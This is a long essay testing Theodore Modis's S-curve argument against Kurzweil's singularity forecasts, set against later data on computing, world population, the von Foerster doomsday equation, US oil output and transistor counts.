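Although the new oil knee alone raises the remaining factor from 10 to 14, together these revisions make the claim stronger, because a ceiling of 14 times the present level rules out far more than a ceiling of 100 times. But the evidence didn't improve between 2006 and 2012. The penetrations in the table shifted mainly because Modis chose different knees. A rule whose inputs can move fourfold in six years can't support a range as narrow as 7 to 14, though the looser bound of 2006 left a margin for such errors.

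### A knee in 2005 or in 2045

The factor is only useful once someone has decided when the knee occurs. The 2006 paper contains two answers.

For supercomputers, Modis extends the trend in one of Kurzweil's charts to 2045 and gets 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as additions) per second. He doubts that growth will continue that long but assumes it for the sake of argument. He allows for further growth by a factor of less than 100 after 2045 and concludes that computers will never reach 10²⁵ operations per second.

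The multiplication is wrong. A hundred times 6 × 10²³ is 6 × 10²⁵, and staying below 10²⁵ would require a factor of less than 17. Even the unrounded factor of 30 gives 1.8 × 10²⁵. The error barely affects the contrast Modis wants to draw, because the number he attributes to Kurzweil, 10⁵⁰, is at least 24 orders of magnitude larger either way.

That number comes from *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, in which the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a one-kilogram computer could run. A system with energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If all the computer's mass were available as energy, the limit would be 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, the figure that HPCwire (2000) reported. Modis is therefore comparing his estimate of where growth will stop with a physical limit, not with a forecast for a particular date.

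In 2012 Modis still expected computing to fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of 10⁵⁰, but now mainly because people would stop wanting so much of it. He compares computing with cars, which buyers no longer want to go faster, and pocket calculators, which nobody needs to be thinner. He could be right, but this is a prediction about demand and doesn't follow from the position of a knee.

The date of the knee matters far more than the arithmetic. If the knee comes in 2045, the factor of 100 does not limit growth before then, and computers could reach everything Kurzweil forecasts for the Singularity, then grow another hundredfold before stopping. If the knee came in 2005, as Kurzweil wrote at the time, the ceiling is lower by all the growth he forecasts between 2005 and 2045, a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁵ for computing power per dollar.

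If the knee was in 2005, Modis's factor of less than 100 is already wrong for that measure, since Kurzweil's own figures show an 11,200-fold increase by 2023. If the knee is in 2045, the prediction can't be proved wrong for another two decades, and Modis would be accepting most of what Kurzweil claims.

Modis does put the knee at the present when he turns to evolutionary milestones, turning points such as the invention of agriculture or the spread of the internet. The intervals between milestones have been getting shorter, and he measures complexity as the inverse of the interval. He dates the internet milestone to 1995 and places the midpoint of the logistic at the fourth milestone after it. The next milestone should then arrive 13.4 years after the internet and the fourth after 25 years, by which point a new one should arrive every six months. After that, milestones should become rarer.

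Modis doesn't show how he gets from a factor of less than 100 to the fourth milestone. In the exponential forecast he printed in 2012, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before. A logistic curve that starts at that pace and has its midpoint four milestones ahead is now at about 5% of its ceiling, so it can still grow by a factor of about 21. A factor of 100 would put the midpoint just after the sixth milestone.

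Modis had also fitted a logistic directly to the milestones. In that fit, growth passes its midpoint around 1990, and *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) gives the penetration at that date as 50.1%. The remaining factor is then 2, and the next milestone arrives 38 years after the internet, rather than the 13.4 years the knee rule predicted. In 2006 he described the two estimates as in good agreement, given how crude the methods were. They agree only that the milestones will eventually slow down, which both methods assume from the start. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as the milestone after the internet, an interval of 28 years, which is longer than the knee rule predicted and shorter than the fit did.

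In a third application, Modis expects the acceleration of progress in general to increase by less than another factor of 100 after 2045. On a logistic that starts at 1% of its ceiling, acceleration increases only about tenfold, peaks when the curve reaches 21% of the ceiling, and then falls. Modis has taken a limit on the level of a quantity and applied it to the quantity's acceleration. This time the error helps Kurzweil's case, because it allows more acceleration than a logistic does.

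### The replies from Vinge and Kurzweil

*Singularity Hypotheses*, the 2012 volume that contains Modis's chapter, follows it with two short replies, one by Kurzweil and one by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity in 1993.

Vinge is friendly toward the cosmic scale of the trend analysis but defines the Singularity differently, as the rise of superhuman intelligence through technology. For him the critical question is therefore what level of computation and software this requires, and whether progress will reach it. He sees good progress on almost all fronts and suggests that, short of a catastrophe such as nuclear war, a future without a singularity might be the strangest outcome.

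Modis concludes that growth by a factor of at most 14 "would fall short of becoming alarming", but under Vinge's definition that depends on how much growth superhuman intelligence requires. A factor of 14 would be enough if superhuman intelligence needed ten times the computing power available at the knee, but even a factor of 100 would be too little if it needed a million times as much. Modis's argument is incomplete without an estimate of this threshold, and Vinge gives no numbers.

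Kurzweil's reply is longer and much less friendly. He accuses Modis of attacking a thesis Kurzweil never held, that every exponential continues forever, and of doing so with S-curves borrowed from Kurzweil's own book. The complaint has some basis, since Modis had admitted in 2006 that he got fed up with the book and stopped reading around page 150. Kurzweil restates the law of accelerating returns as a claim about the capacity and price-performance (what a fixed sum of money buys) of information technologies.

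On this reading, most of Modis's evidence is irrelevant. Population, economic output, car accidents, AIDS deaths and nuclear power are not information technologies. Internet use should be measured in bits transmitted, because the number of people doing anything is bound to level off. Transistors per chip track only a single paradigm. Kurzweil prefers to measure computing in calculations per second per constant dollar, and he reports that this measure had grown for over a century without slowing.

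But Modis had reason to choose these measures. Kurzweil's book charts US economic output, which he presented as exponential, and the spread of the internet. It also names Moore's law among the trends nearing the knee. Kurzweil had claimed that "a lot of different areas" were reaching the knee together, but by 2012 he was defending a narrower thesis.

Kurzweil quotes the sentence about one order of magnitude but never examines the cases behind it. He answers with a different ceiling, the physical limit from his 2005 book. He writes that this limit leaves room for price-performance to improve "trillions fold", and he notes that it has already improved that much since the first computers. The point about envelope curves, which he dismisses as irrelevant, matters because an envelope with a ceiling would end the growth he describes. But Modis never estimates the ceiling of computing's envelope,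 so Kurzweil had no figure to refute.

He also objects to Modis's statement that "singularitarians" measure intelligence by speed of calculation, and points out that about a hundred pages of his book discuss improvements in software. His reply cites an example from Martin Grötschel, a German expert in optimisation. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Of this 43-million-fold improvement, faster processors account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The example covers the years before Kurzweil's knee, so it shows how much a technology can improve before reaching the knee, but not how much it can improve afterwards.

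Using price-performance as the measure raises a problem that neither man mentions. In 2006 Modis had explained Kurzweil's double exponential as the result of dividing a rising logistic, the performance of processors, by a falling one, their price. He believed this removed any reason to expect endless growth. But a falling logistic approaches zero, and in its later stages it shrinks by a constant percentage every year. Once performance has levelled off, dividing it by such a price gives exponential growth with no ceiling. A minimum price would restore the ceiling, but Modis doesn't estimate one.

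## World population

World population suits a logistic curve better than any of Modis's other cases. Its growth rate has been falling for sixty years, and demographers expect a peak for reasons that don't depend on curve fitting. There are also two decades of new data since Modis first used the case against Kurzweil.

### One ceiling and several knees

Modis fitted a logistic curve to twentieth-century population data. He said most experts, including Kurzweil, accepted its ceiling of 9 billion. In his chart, the data follow an exponential in the early decades and depart from it in the 1970s.

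From his two knees, 2.5 billion people in 1950 and 700 million in the seventeenth century, the population would grow by factors of 3.6 and 13 to reach the ceiling. The second factor is 3.6 times the first because 2.5 billion is 3.6 times 700 million. That ratio doesn't depend on the ceiling, so a better forecast of the ceiling wouldn't bring the two factors closer together.

The seventeenth-century figure is also doubtful. Worldometer's *world population*, a statistics page with estimates back to the year 1, gives 500 million for 1650 and does not reach 700 million until 1750. Modis wrote in 2012 that any knee would have to come before the 1980s, by which time the slowdown was plain. The table shows the remaining factor for each date under his ceiling and under the United Nations' current projected peak.

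| Knee | Population (billions) | Factor, ceiling of 9 billion | Factor, peak of 10.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650, Worldometer's estimate | 0.5 | 18 | 21 |
| 1650, Modis's estimate | 0.7 | 13 | 15 |
| 1850 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| 1950 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1980 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

All of these factors are below 100, as Modis said they would be. But with a ceiling of 9 billion, any knee in the past two thousand years would give a factor below 100. A factor of 100 would require a knee at 90 million people, and Worldometer estimates the population in the year 1 at 200 million. Modis's narrower range of 7 to 14 is harder to meet, and the factor falls within it only if the knee came between the early eighteenth century and about 1860.

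A further ambiguity comes from the curve itself. A plain logistic can't describe the whole twentieth century, because its percentage growth rate only ever falls, while the growth rate of world population rose until the 1960s. Modis got round this in his 2012 fit by standing the S-curve on a constant base, which he calls a pedestal. If the base is B, the total N grows at the rate

a(N − B)(M − N) / ((M − B)N)

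The percentage growth rate is highest when N = √(BM). It peaked in 1963, when the population was 3.2 billion, so if M is 9 billion, the base B would have to be about 1.1 billion. In that case, the part of the population that follows the S-curve was only about 17% of its ceiling in 1950 and could still grow by a factor of just under 6, instead of 3.6.

### How far the 9 billion has held

The UN's 2024 population projections are still its newest. Engelman (2026), in *Demographic and Contraceptive Research, Technology, and Education to Support Sustainable Population Dynamics*, a presentation to the UN's population commission, expects the next revision in mid-2027. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which reproduces the yearly figures from the 2024 projections, gives a mid-2026 population of 8.30 billion, which is 92% of Modis's ceiling.

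Population will probably pass Modis's ceiling. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) projects 9 billion people in 2037 and a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, 14% above the ceiling. Much of this growth is already built into the age structure. There are so many young people that the number of women of childbearing age will keep rising until the late 2050s. The UN attributes 1.4 billion of the growth it expects by 2054 to this momentum, which alone would raise the population from 8.2 billion in 2024 to 9.6 billion.

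Other forecasters expect less growth than the UN. Engelman compares projections for 2050: about 9.7 billion from the UN, 9.25 billion from the Wittgenstein Centre, a demographic institute that gives more weight to education, and 9.0 to 9.2 billion from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which expects very low fertility. Even the lowest of these projections reaches Modis's ceiling.

The current pace of growth is stronger evidence against a ceiling of 9 billion than any projection. World population is now at 92% of that ceiling, and at that point on a logistic curve, yearly growth falls to 29% of its peak. Yearly growth peaked in 1990 at 93.7 million people, so if the ceiling were 9 billion, the population should now be growing by about 27 million a year, or 30 million if the curve starts from a base of 1.1 billion. The UN puts the increase for 2026 at 69 million.

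The ceiling in Modis's forecast may have come out low because of when he made it. After 1990 the yearly increase in world population fell for most of a decade, to 82 million in 1999, as it does on a logistic curve past its midpoint. It then rose to 91 million in 2012 before falling again. A curve fitted to data that ended in the early 2000s would have included the first decline but missed the recovery.

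The UN has been lowering its forecast of peak population. Its previous revision, from 2022, put the peak at 10.4 billion in 2086, and unexpectedly low fertility in China and other large countries explains part of the change since then (Nater 2024, *New UN population projections*). The UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier.

Nobody knows the current world population exactly. Only about a quarter of countries have held a census since the pandemic began in 2020, by Engelman's count. India last completed one in 2011 and Nigeria in 2006–07. The UN estimates that the population reached eight billion in 2022, while the US Census Bureau estimates September 2023.

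An error of 14% would be respectable for a forecast made twenty years ago from a curve with a few parameters. It also makes little difference to the argument about the knee, since the growth factor remaining in 1950 rises only from 3.6 to 4.1.

### The same population over two thousand years

The ceiling depends on the period chosen for the fit. Modis's longer fit, to the years 0 to 2000, has a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, which is 2,500 times a knee of 700 million.

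Modis writes that population had reached 23% of this ceiling, which can't be right. Six billion people, roughly the population in 2000, are 0.3% of 1.75 trillion, while 23% would be about 400 billion. The percentage is more likely to be wrong than the ceiling. He says the data cover only the beginning of the S-curve and are compatible with an exponential, but at 23% of the ceiling the matching exponential would already be 30% above the S-curve. He also defends the ceiling by comparing it with Cesare Marchetti's 1979 calculation that the Earth could support about a trillion people, given its resources, energy, housing and environment.

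The two fits differ so much partly because Modis used points fifty years apart for the longer one. Population grew by about 33% between 1850 and 1900, by 56% between 1900 and 1950, and by 148% between 1950 and 2000, so the series shows no sign of a ceiling. The growth rate had been falling since 1963, but the peak and the slowdown both fall within the last fifty-year step. The slowdown will show up in the next point, since the UN projects growth of 57% between 2000 and 2050.

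Recent data rule out the larger curve as a description of this century. A logistic curve at less than 1% of its ceiling should grow at an almost constant percentage rate, but population's actual growth rate fell from 1.35% in 2000 to 0.83% in 2026. The long curve could still be the envelope of several shorter ones, as Modis suggests, but the population figures contain no sign yet of the next one.

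### Faster than exponential

The long record of world population fits neither an exponential, on which every doubling takes the same time, nor a logistic, on which each doubling takes longer than the last. By Worldometer's figures, population doubled from 0.5 to 1 billion in 154 years, to 2 billion in another 126, and to 4 billion in another 44. Only the latest doubling, which took 48 years and reached 8 billion in 2022, was slower than the one before it.

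Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, described this acceleration with an equation. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958 and fitted them to

dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k)

When k is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. The mathematician Brad Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the best fit has k close to 1, which makes growth proportional to the square of the population. The solution is then the hyperbola N = C/(T − t), which has a singularity at T. Von Foerster and his colleagues put T at Friday, 13 November 2026.

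The fit is very good. Choosing C so that the curve passes through the 1960 population of 3.0 billion makes C about 200 billion, and the formula then gives the following figures.

| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1650 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| 1750 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| 1850 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
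| 2010 | 12 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |

It is less accurate for the distant past. For the year 1 it gives 0.1 billion people, half of Worldometer's estimate, although historians' estimates for that period differ by a factor of three.

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation in 1993, in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Suppose that technology determines how many people the world can support, so that population N is proportional to the level of technology A. Suppose also that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so that the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people:

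N = c₁A and dA/dt = c₂NA

Substituting the first into the second gives dN/dt = c₂N², which is von Foerster's equation with k = 1. More people produce more inventions, which support more people. Kurzweil considered the same equation for the growth of knowledge but rejected it because it leads to infinity.

Kremer's assumption about inventors is crude, since a few places, such as ancient Greece and England during the Industrial Revolution, produced far more inventions than their populations would suggest. But unlike Kurzweil's exponential and Modis's logistic, his model can account for a growth rate that rose for centuries.

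### What ended the pattern

The date passed three weeks ago with about 8.3 billion people alive. Population growth had left the hyperbolic pattern long before, but the total took decades to fall behind the curve. The growth rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963 and then declined, whereas the equation required it to keep rising. Population had grown faster than the curve in the 1950s and 1960s, so it was still ahead in 1987, when Stuart Umpleby of George Washington University published an update called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates the start of the shortfall to about 1993, while Willms finds population slightly ahead in 1994.

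Hyperbolic growth was certain to hit some limit, because its doubling time shrinks to zero and people can't have children that quickly. Slate Star Codex Abridged's *1960*, an essay on von Foerster's model, puts the limit at one doubling per generation, even in ideal conditions. This is a little strict, since six surviving children per woman would triple a population in a generation. With 25-year generations, one doubling per generation means growth of about 2.8% a year, a rate the hyperbola would have exceeded from about 1991.

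Population never got that far, because people began to have fewer children. Worldometer's estimates of average births per woman fall from 5.07 in 1965 to 3.31 in 1990 and 2.24 in 2025, close to the 2.1 that keeps a population constant in the long run. In Kremer's terms, technology kept advancing, but people stopped using the gains to raise larger families. Modis attributes the change to rising living standards, which give people things they would rather do than raise children. He doubts that deliberate policy contributed much, because only China, with about a fifth of the world's people, imposed birth control nationwide by law.

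This explanation fits the evidence, but it differs from the logistic's mechanism, in which growth slows as resources become scarce, as when rabbits in a fenced field run out of grass. Fertility has fallen furthest in countries where food is plentiful, such as South Korea, where women now have 0.73 children on average. The 9 billion in Modis's fit therefore doesn't measure how many people the Earth can feed, and Marchetti's trillion could be the correct carrying capacity even if the population never approaches it.

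A population limit set by people's choices can also fall. A logistic curve approaches its limit and stays there, but the UN projects that world population will shrink after its peak and be losing almost 13 million people a year by 2100. According to Nater, China's population is expected to drop from 1.4 billion to 633 million by then.

Nobody could have read any of this from the curve in 1960. The data then available fitted a hyperbola, which has no ceiling, and even the date of its singularity was uncertain. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on the physics blog rf.mokslasplius.lt, finds that a slightly different exponent moves the date to about 2100 and still gives a reasonable fit. Von Foerster and his colleagues were writing three years before the growth rate peaked. If the UN is right about the size of the eventual population peak, population will by then have grown by a factor of 3.4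 from its 1960 level.

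## Oil production in the United States

A fitted ceiling seems safer for oil than for population, because the amount of oil under the United States is fixed, while people can change how many children they have. Modis fits a logistic to the running total of US crude output since 1859, when commercial production began. At his later knee, the total is 7% of the ceiling and can still grow by a factor of about 14.

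He uses the running total because the yearly output of a finite resource rises from zero and eventually returns there, so it can't follow an S-curve. If the total follows a logistic, yearly output follows a bell-shaped curve, which peaks when producers have extracted half of the oil they will ever extract. The total also smooths the data, because one good or bad year hardly moves it. Output in 2008, for example, was less than 1% of everything the country had produced by then. This smoothness helps when estimating a ceiling, but it makes it harder to see when the data begin to depart from the fitted curve.

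### Hubbert's peak

Half a century before Modis, M. King Hubbert (1956), a geologist at the oil company Shell, used the same bell shape in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* to forecast that US oil output would peak between 1965 and 1970. Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, explains that Hubbert assumed that output begins and ends at zero and that the area under the curve equals all the oil that producers will ever recover. Raising that total by a third, from 150 billion barrels to 200 billion, delayed the forecast peak by only five years, from 1965 to 1970.

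Hubbert drew these curves by hand and adopted the logistic equation later. He took his two ceilings from other geologists. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*, he then realised that he could estimate the ceiling by fitting a curve to the production figures. Modis uses the same method. It removes some guesswork but relies entirely on past production, whereas a geologist's estimate can take account of oil that nobody has drilled for yet.

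Output did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, compared with 3 billion in Hubbert's higher forecast. Production then declined for 38 years, and many people took this as proof of his theory.

### How good the fit looked in 2005

Canuto and Mazza (2021), in *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation*, fitted a logistic curve to US oil output up to 2005. The curve has a ceiling of 36.6 billion cubic metres, or about 230 billion barrels, and a midpoint in early 1976. They calculate a standard deviation of less than 0.5% for the ceiling.

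Modis's ceiling was probably close to Canuto and Mazza's. He doesn't state it, but he puts penetration at 7% in the early 1930s and around 20% in 1951, and their curve reaches 7% in 1931 and 19% in 1951. The vertical axis of his chart ends at 250 billion barrels, so his ceiling can't have been higher than that.

By 2005, cumulative production had reached 84% of Canuto and Mazza's ceiling. It was far past the stage where an exponential fits as well as an S-curve, and yearly output had been falling for most of the previous 35 years. Few growth processes have such a long record on both sides of the midpoint.

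The fit already had one visible flaw, though, because yearly output peaked in 1970, about six years before the curve's midpoint. Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, a field with 13 billion recoverable barrels, is probably part of the reason. Visualizing Energy's *The history of oil production in the United States* dates its discovery to 1968 and its first production to 1977. By the early 1990s Alaska supplied nearly a quarter of US oil. The resource base had therefore changed once already, but not by enough to ruin the fit.

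### Shale

In a conventional reservoir, oil sits in the pores of permeable rock and flows towards a well. Shale also contains oil, but its pores connect so poorly that little of it can flow. In the early 2000s, US companies began to combine two techniques to extract it. Horizontal drilling runs a well sideways through the shale layer. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid and opens paths for the oil.

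Production from shale and similar rock rose from 0.2 million barrels a day in 2007 to 4.2 million in 2014, according to *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* (2016). Production in old oil regions such as the Permian Basin, in western Texas and New Mexico, began to grow again. New Mexico's output more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, from 378 million barrels a year to 819 million.

The table compares actual US oil output with Canuto and Mazza's fit to the data up to 2005. The actual figures come from Deming and the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

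| Year | Actual output (billion barrels) | Fitted curve (billion barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 2008 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 2018 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 2025 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

EIA's *U.S. crude oil production rose in 2025, setting new record* (2026) reports a 2025 average of 13.6 million barrels a day. That is about 40% above the 1970 peak and seven times the fitted curve's value.

Yearly US oil output roughly halved between 1970 and 2008 and then nearly tripled. It never levelled off, contrary to the common summary that it did so because its growth was logistic. Cumulative output didn't level off either. Its growth rate fell to about 0.9% in 2008 and then rose to 1.9% in 2025, whereas the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve can only fall.

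The causal claim is also doubtful, since a curve can fit the data well without explaining it. Deming gives the example of Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal. Its production history closely follows a symmetrical bell curve, but production fell because demand fell, while there was still coal left to mine.

### Past the ceiling

The United States had produced about 258 billion barrels of oil by the end of 2025. Deming puts the total at 239 billion by 2021, and the EIA reports another 18.9 billion for 2022 to 2025. Cumulative production passed Canuto and Mazza's fitted ceiling around the end of 2019 and is now 28 billion barrels, or 12%, above it. It is also 8 billion barrels, or 3%, above the top of Modis's chart, which it passed in 2024. The country produces about 5 billion barrels a year.

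The 12% overshoot is more than twenty times Canuto and Mazza's standard deviation, which was under 0.5%, or little more than 1 billion barrels. The standard deviation measures how tightly the data determine the ceiling if the curve is the right one, and doesn't account for the possibility that it isn't. Canuto and Mazza remark that the deviations from their fit look more like errors in the model than errors of measurement.

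Cumulative production has also exceeded Modis's narrow range. If the knee was at 7% of a ceiling between 230 and 250 billion barrels, it was at 16 to 17.5 billion. The total has since grown by a factor of 15 or 16, more than the 14 he allowed in 2012. His bound of 100 still holds. Exceeding it would require a total of at least 1.6 trillion barrels, which would take about another 270 years at the 2025 rate.

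The miss is bigger for yearly output than for the running total, because the total still includes all the oil from the decades when the curve fitted well. On a logistic curve, yearly output can grow by at most a factor of 3.8 after a penetration of 7%. Canuto and Mazza's curve gives about 0.86 billion barrels a year at 7%, and output in 2025 was 5.8 times as high.

### What a fitted ceiling assumes

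Geologists were arguing about this weakness before Hubbert made his forecast. At a United Nations conference in 1949, A. I. Levorsen claimed that an undiscovered oil pool exists only as an idea in a geologist's mind, and that estimates would keep rising as ideas developed. Hubbert objected that the size of the resource doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about it. He was right about the oil in the ground, but a logistic curve describes the oil people extract, and the curve's ceiling depends on their methods. Economics from the Top Down's *US Oil-and-Gas Production* (2026) likewise attributes Hubbert's error to treating recoverable oil as a matter of geology alone, when it also depends on technology and social structure.

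Even in conventional fields, the amount of oil recovered depends heavily on the method. According to Canuto and Mazza, natural pressure brings up only 5 to 10% of the oil in a reservoir. Injecting water or gas raises the share to between 15 and 40%, and companies then abandon the field with about two-thirds of its oil still there. Newer techniques aim for 60%. Raising recovery from a third to 60% everywhere would multiply the ceiling by 1.8 without any new discoveries.

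Recovering all the oil would triple the ceiling, to about 43 times the level at the knee. That is still below a factor of 100, although the figure leaves out shale. The bound of 100 probably holds for US oil because the rocks contain too little oil to exceed it, whatever curve production follows. The physical limits on computing are far more distant and don't guarantee such a bound.

Hubbert wrote as early as 1941 that a resource could have more than one peak. His 1956 paper gave the example of Illinois, where oil output had peaked twice. The second peak was about four times as high as the first because companies had begun to explore with seismographs in 1937. He nevertheless used a single bell curve for his national forecast, like the one he saw in Ohio, where output had declined slowly since the 1890s. Ohio's output later passed that old peak too, reaching 27 million barrels in 2019 and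 51 million in 2025.

### The reply that shale is a second S-curve

In *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics*, Modis (2024) treats shale oil as a "mutation", a new species that grows into its own niche. Using data up to early 2018, he fits one logistic curve to oil from traditional wells and another to oil from fracking. He finds the first curve 85% complete and the second 30%.

The evidence partly supports him. By his figures, traditional output rose above its declining trend between 2012 and 2017 but then returned to it. His fit implies about 12 billion barrels of fracked oil by early 2018, and shale has supplied most of the nearly 36 billion barrels that the country has produced since then. Without this oil, the country's total is probably still below the old ceiling of 230 billion barrels. So a logistic may still describe one method of production reasonably well.

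But this reply undermines Modis's use of the oil case against Kurzweil. Production data in 2005 showed no sign of a second curve. If a new method can start one at any time, the ceiling of the first curve limits only what the old method will produce, and we can't use it to predict how far the whole process will grow. Kurzweil makes the same point about computing paradigms.

Modis argues that a fitted curve already accounts for technological breakthroughs and new reserves, because these also occurred during the years it covers, and that only an unprecedented event could invalidate it. The same argument could have been made in 2005. The period of the fit included the seismograph, offshore drilling and Alaska, yet shale oil still pushed production off the curve. Analysts could tell only afterwards that fracking, unlike the seismograph, was such an event.

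The second curve has since proved too low. Adding his two logistics together, Modis forecast total output of 4.06 billion barrels in 2020 and 2.90 billion in 2025. The 2020 forecast was only 2% too low, despite the pandemic, but actual output in 2025 was 71% above the forecast. His yearly figures imply a ceiling for fracked oil of about 40 billion barrels, with a stated uncertainty of 30%. Raising that ceiling by the full 30% and moving the midpoint later by the year and a half he allows gives a total of about 4.1 billion barrels for 2025, which is still too low.

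His curve for traditional oil was also too low, but by less. It gives 0.86 billion barrels for 2025, while the Gulf of Mexico, Alaska and California, where most oil comes from conventional fields, together produced 0.94 billion.

Canuto and Mazza also added a second logistic, with a ceiling of 46 billion barrels and a midpoint in 2020. Together their curves give 2.7 billion barrels for 2025, about the same as Modis's forecast, and a combined ceiling of 276 billion. JPT's *US crude output hits new high in 2025* (2026) reports that the EIA expects output of 13.7 million barrels a day in 2026 and 14.2 million in 2027. If production then stays at that level, cumulative production will pass the combined ceiling in 2029. Canuto and Mazza also suspect that a bump around 2015 hides a third logistic, which would raise the ceiling again.

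Forecasters who didn't use logistic curves also underestimated shale oil production. In 2015 the EIA expected production from shale and similar rock to peak at 5.6 million barrels a day in 2020. *Regional Oil Extraction and Consumption* assumed an upper limit of about 5 million and estimated that output had already peaked in the summer of 2015. In Modis's figures, fracked oil production was about 7 million barrels a day by 2018.

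Shale output may still fall steeply, as these curves suggest, and Economics from the Top Down points to signs of a coming bust. A bust would slow the growth of the running total but couldn't bring it back under the old ceiling.

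## Transistors on a chip

The date of the knee was disputable for population and oil. For Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, Modis accepted Kurzweil's claim that the knee was close in 2005, so growth since then tests Modis's factor directly.

### Moore's law and its revisions

In 1965 Moore noted that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He expected this to continue for at least ten years, which would put 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. In 1975 he revised the forecast, predicting that the count would double every year until about 1980 and every two years after that. The popular figure of 18 months comes from David House, an Intel executive, and refers to chip performance, not the number of transistors.

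Modis lists the doubling times as one year, then 18 months, then two years, and takes the increases as a hint of an S-curve, though not as proof. Without House's 18-month figure, there was only one slowdown, and it fits a logistic badly. A logistic's percentage growth rate falls to half its initial value by the midpoint. If the change from one-year to two-year doubling had been that slowdown, chips would have reached half their ceiling by about 1980, with one doubling left. Motorola's 68000 processor had 68,000 transistors in 1979, and the transistor count of the largest chips has since doubled about 21 times.

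### The forecasts of 2006 and 2012

In 2006, Modis allowed for five more generations of chips, which meant growth by a factor of less than 32. In 2012 he allowed for only three more, which reduced the factor to less than 8.

The number five may have been out of date when Modis used it. He mentions in 2012 that Moore, in 1995, had expected five more generations. Intel's Pentium Pro of that year had 5.5 million transistors, and five doublings from there come to 176 million, which Intel passed in 2002.

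The 2012 chapter also fits an S-curve to the counts, with the constraint that it must level off by the late 2020s. Modis calls this constraint conservative. He doesn't state the ceiling, but the vertical axis of his chart ends at 10 billion transistors, so the ceiling is probably close to that. (The time axis stops in 2020, shortly before the curve levels off.)

Modis proposed testing this curve against Poulson, an Itanium processor that Intel was about to announce, and he thought it favoured the S-curve over the exponential. Intel launched Poulson that November with 3.1 billion transistors (Intel, 2012). Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, had 2,250 transistors in November 1971, and doubling that every two years for 41 years gives 3.3 billion, so Poulson was almost exactly on Moore's law. It fell short only of the steeper exponential that matches Modis's S-curve. That exponential would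 be at about 4.5 billion if the S-curve's ceiling is 10 billion.

### The counts since 2005

Chip makers print many copies of a circuit on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, then cut the wafer into pieces called dies. The finished component, called a package, may combine several dies.

Kurzweil's chart *Transistors per Microprocessor* uses Intel's data, so the table starts with the largest Intel processor on sale in 2005, an Itanium 2 with 592 million transistors. The newest entry is NVIDIA's Rubin, an AI processor. NVIDIA gives its total as 336 billion transistors, nearly all of them on two large dies, with up to 168 billion on each. Its predecessor, Blackwell, also has two dies, and Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) puts its total at 208 billion. Cerebras (2024) cuts one square, about 215 millimetres across, from each wafer and sells it as a single processor with 4 trillion transistors.

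| Processor | What the count covers | Transistors (billion) | Multiple of 2005 | Multiple of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Itanium 2, on sale in 2005 | one die | 0.592 | 1 | – |
| Intel Poulson, 2012 | one die | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1 |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids, 2023 | one die of four | 11–12 | 19–20 | 3.5–3.9 |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids, 2023 | package | 44–48 | 74–81 | 14–15 |
| NVIDIA Blackwell, 2024 | one die of two | 104 | 176 | 34 |
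| NVIDIA Blackwell, 2024 | package | 208 | 351 | 67 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, 2026 | one die of two | 168 | 284 | 54 |
| NVIDIA Rubin, 2026 | package | 336 | 568 | 108 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, 2024 | single square cut from a wafer | 4,000 | 6,800 | 1,300 |

Industry-wide growth has exceeded both of Modis's forecasts. NVIDIA put more than 32 times the 2005 number of transistors on a single die in 2017, and more than 100 times in 2022. The factor of 8 from 2012 corresponds to 24.8 billion transistors, and Amazon's Graviton2, a general-purpose server processor, had 30 billion in 2019. Chips passed the fitted ceiling of about 10 billion within a few years, and a Qualcomm server processor had 18 billion in 2017.

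Intel's processors are an exception. A Sapphire Rapids die has less than four times as many transistors as Poulson, and only slightly more than Modis's fitted ceiling. If his forecast had been about the number of transistors on Intel's dies, it would look quite good. But Kurzweil's claim was about the technology, and other companies took that technology further.

How the growth in transistor counts compares with the factor of 100 also depends on the starting chip. In July 2006 Intel launched an Itanium with 1.7 billion transistors, nearly three times as many as its predecessor. A Rubin die has 99 times as many transistors as that Itanium, and the Rubin package has 198 times as many. The Rubin die has about 550 times as many as NVIDIA's largest die of 2005, which had 303 million.

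### Dies and packages

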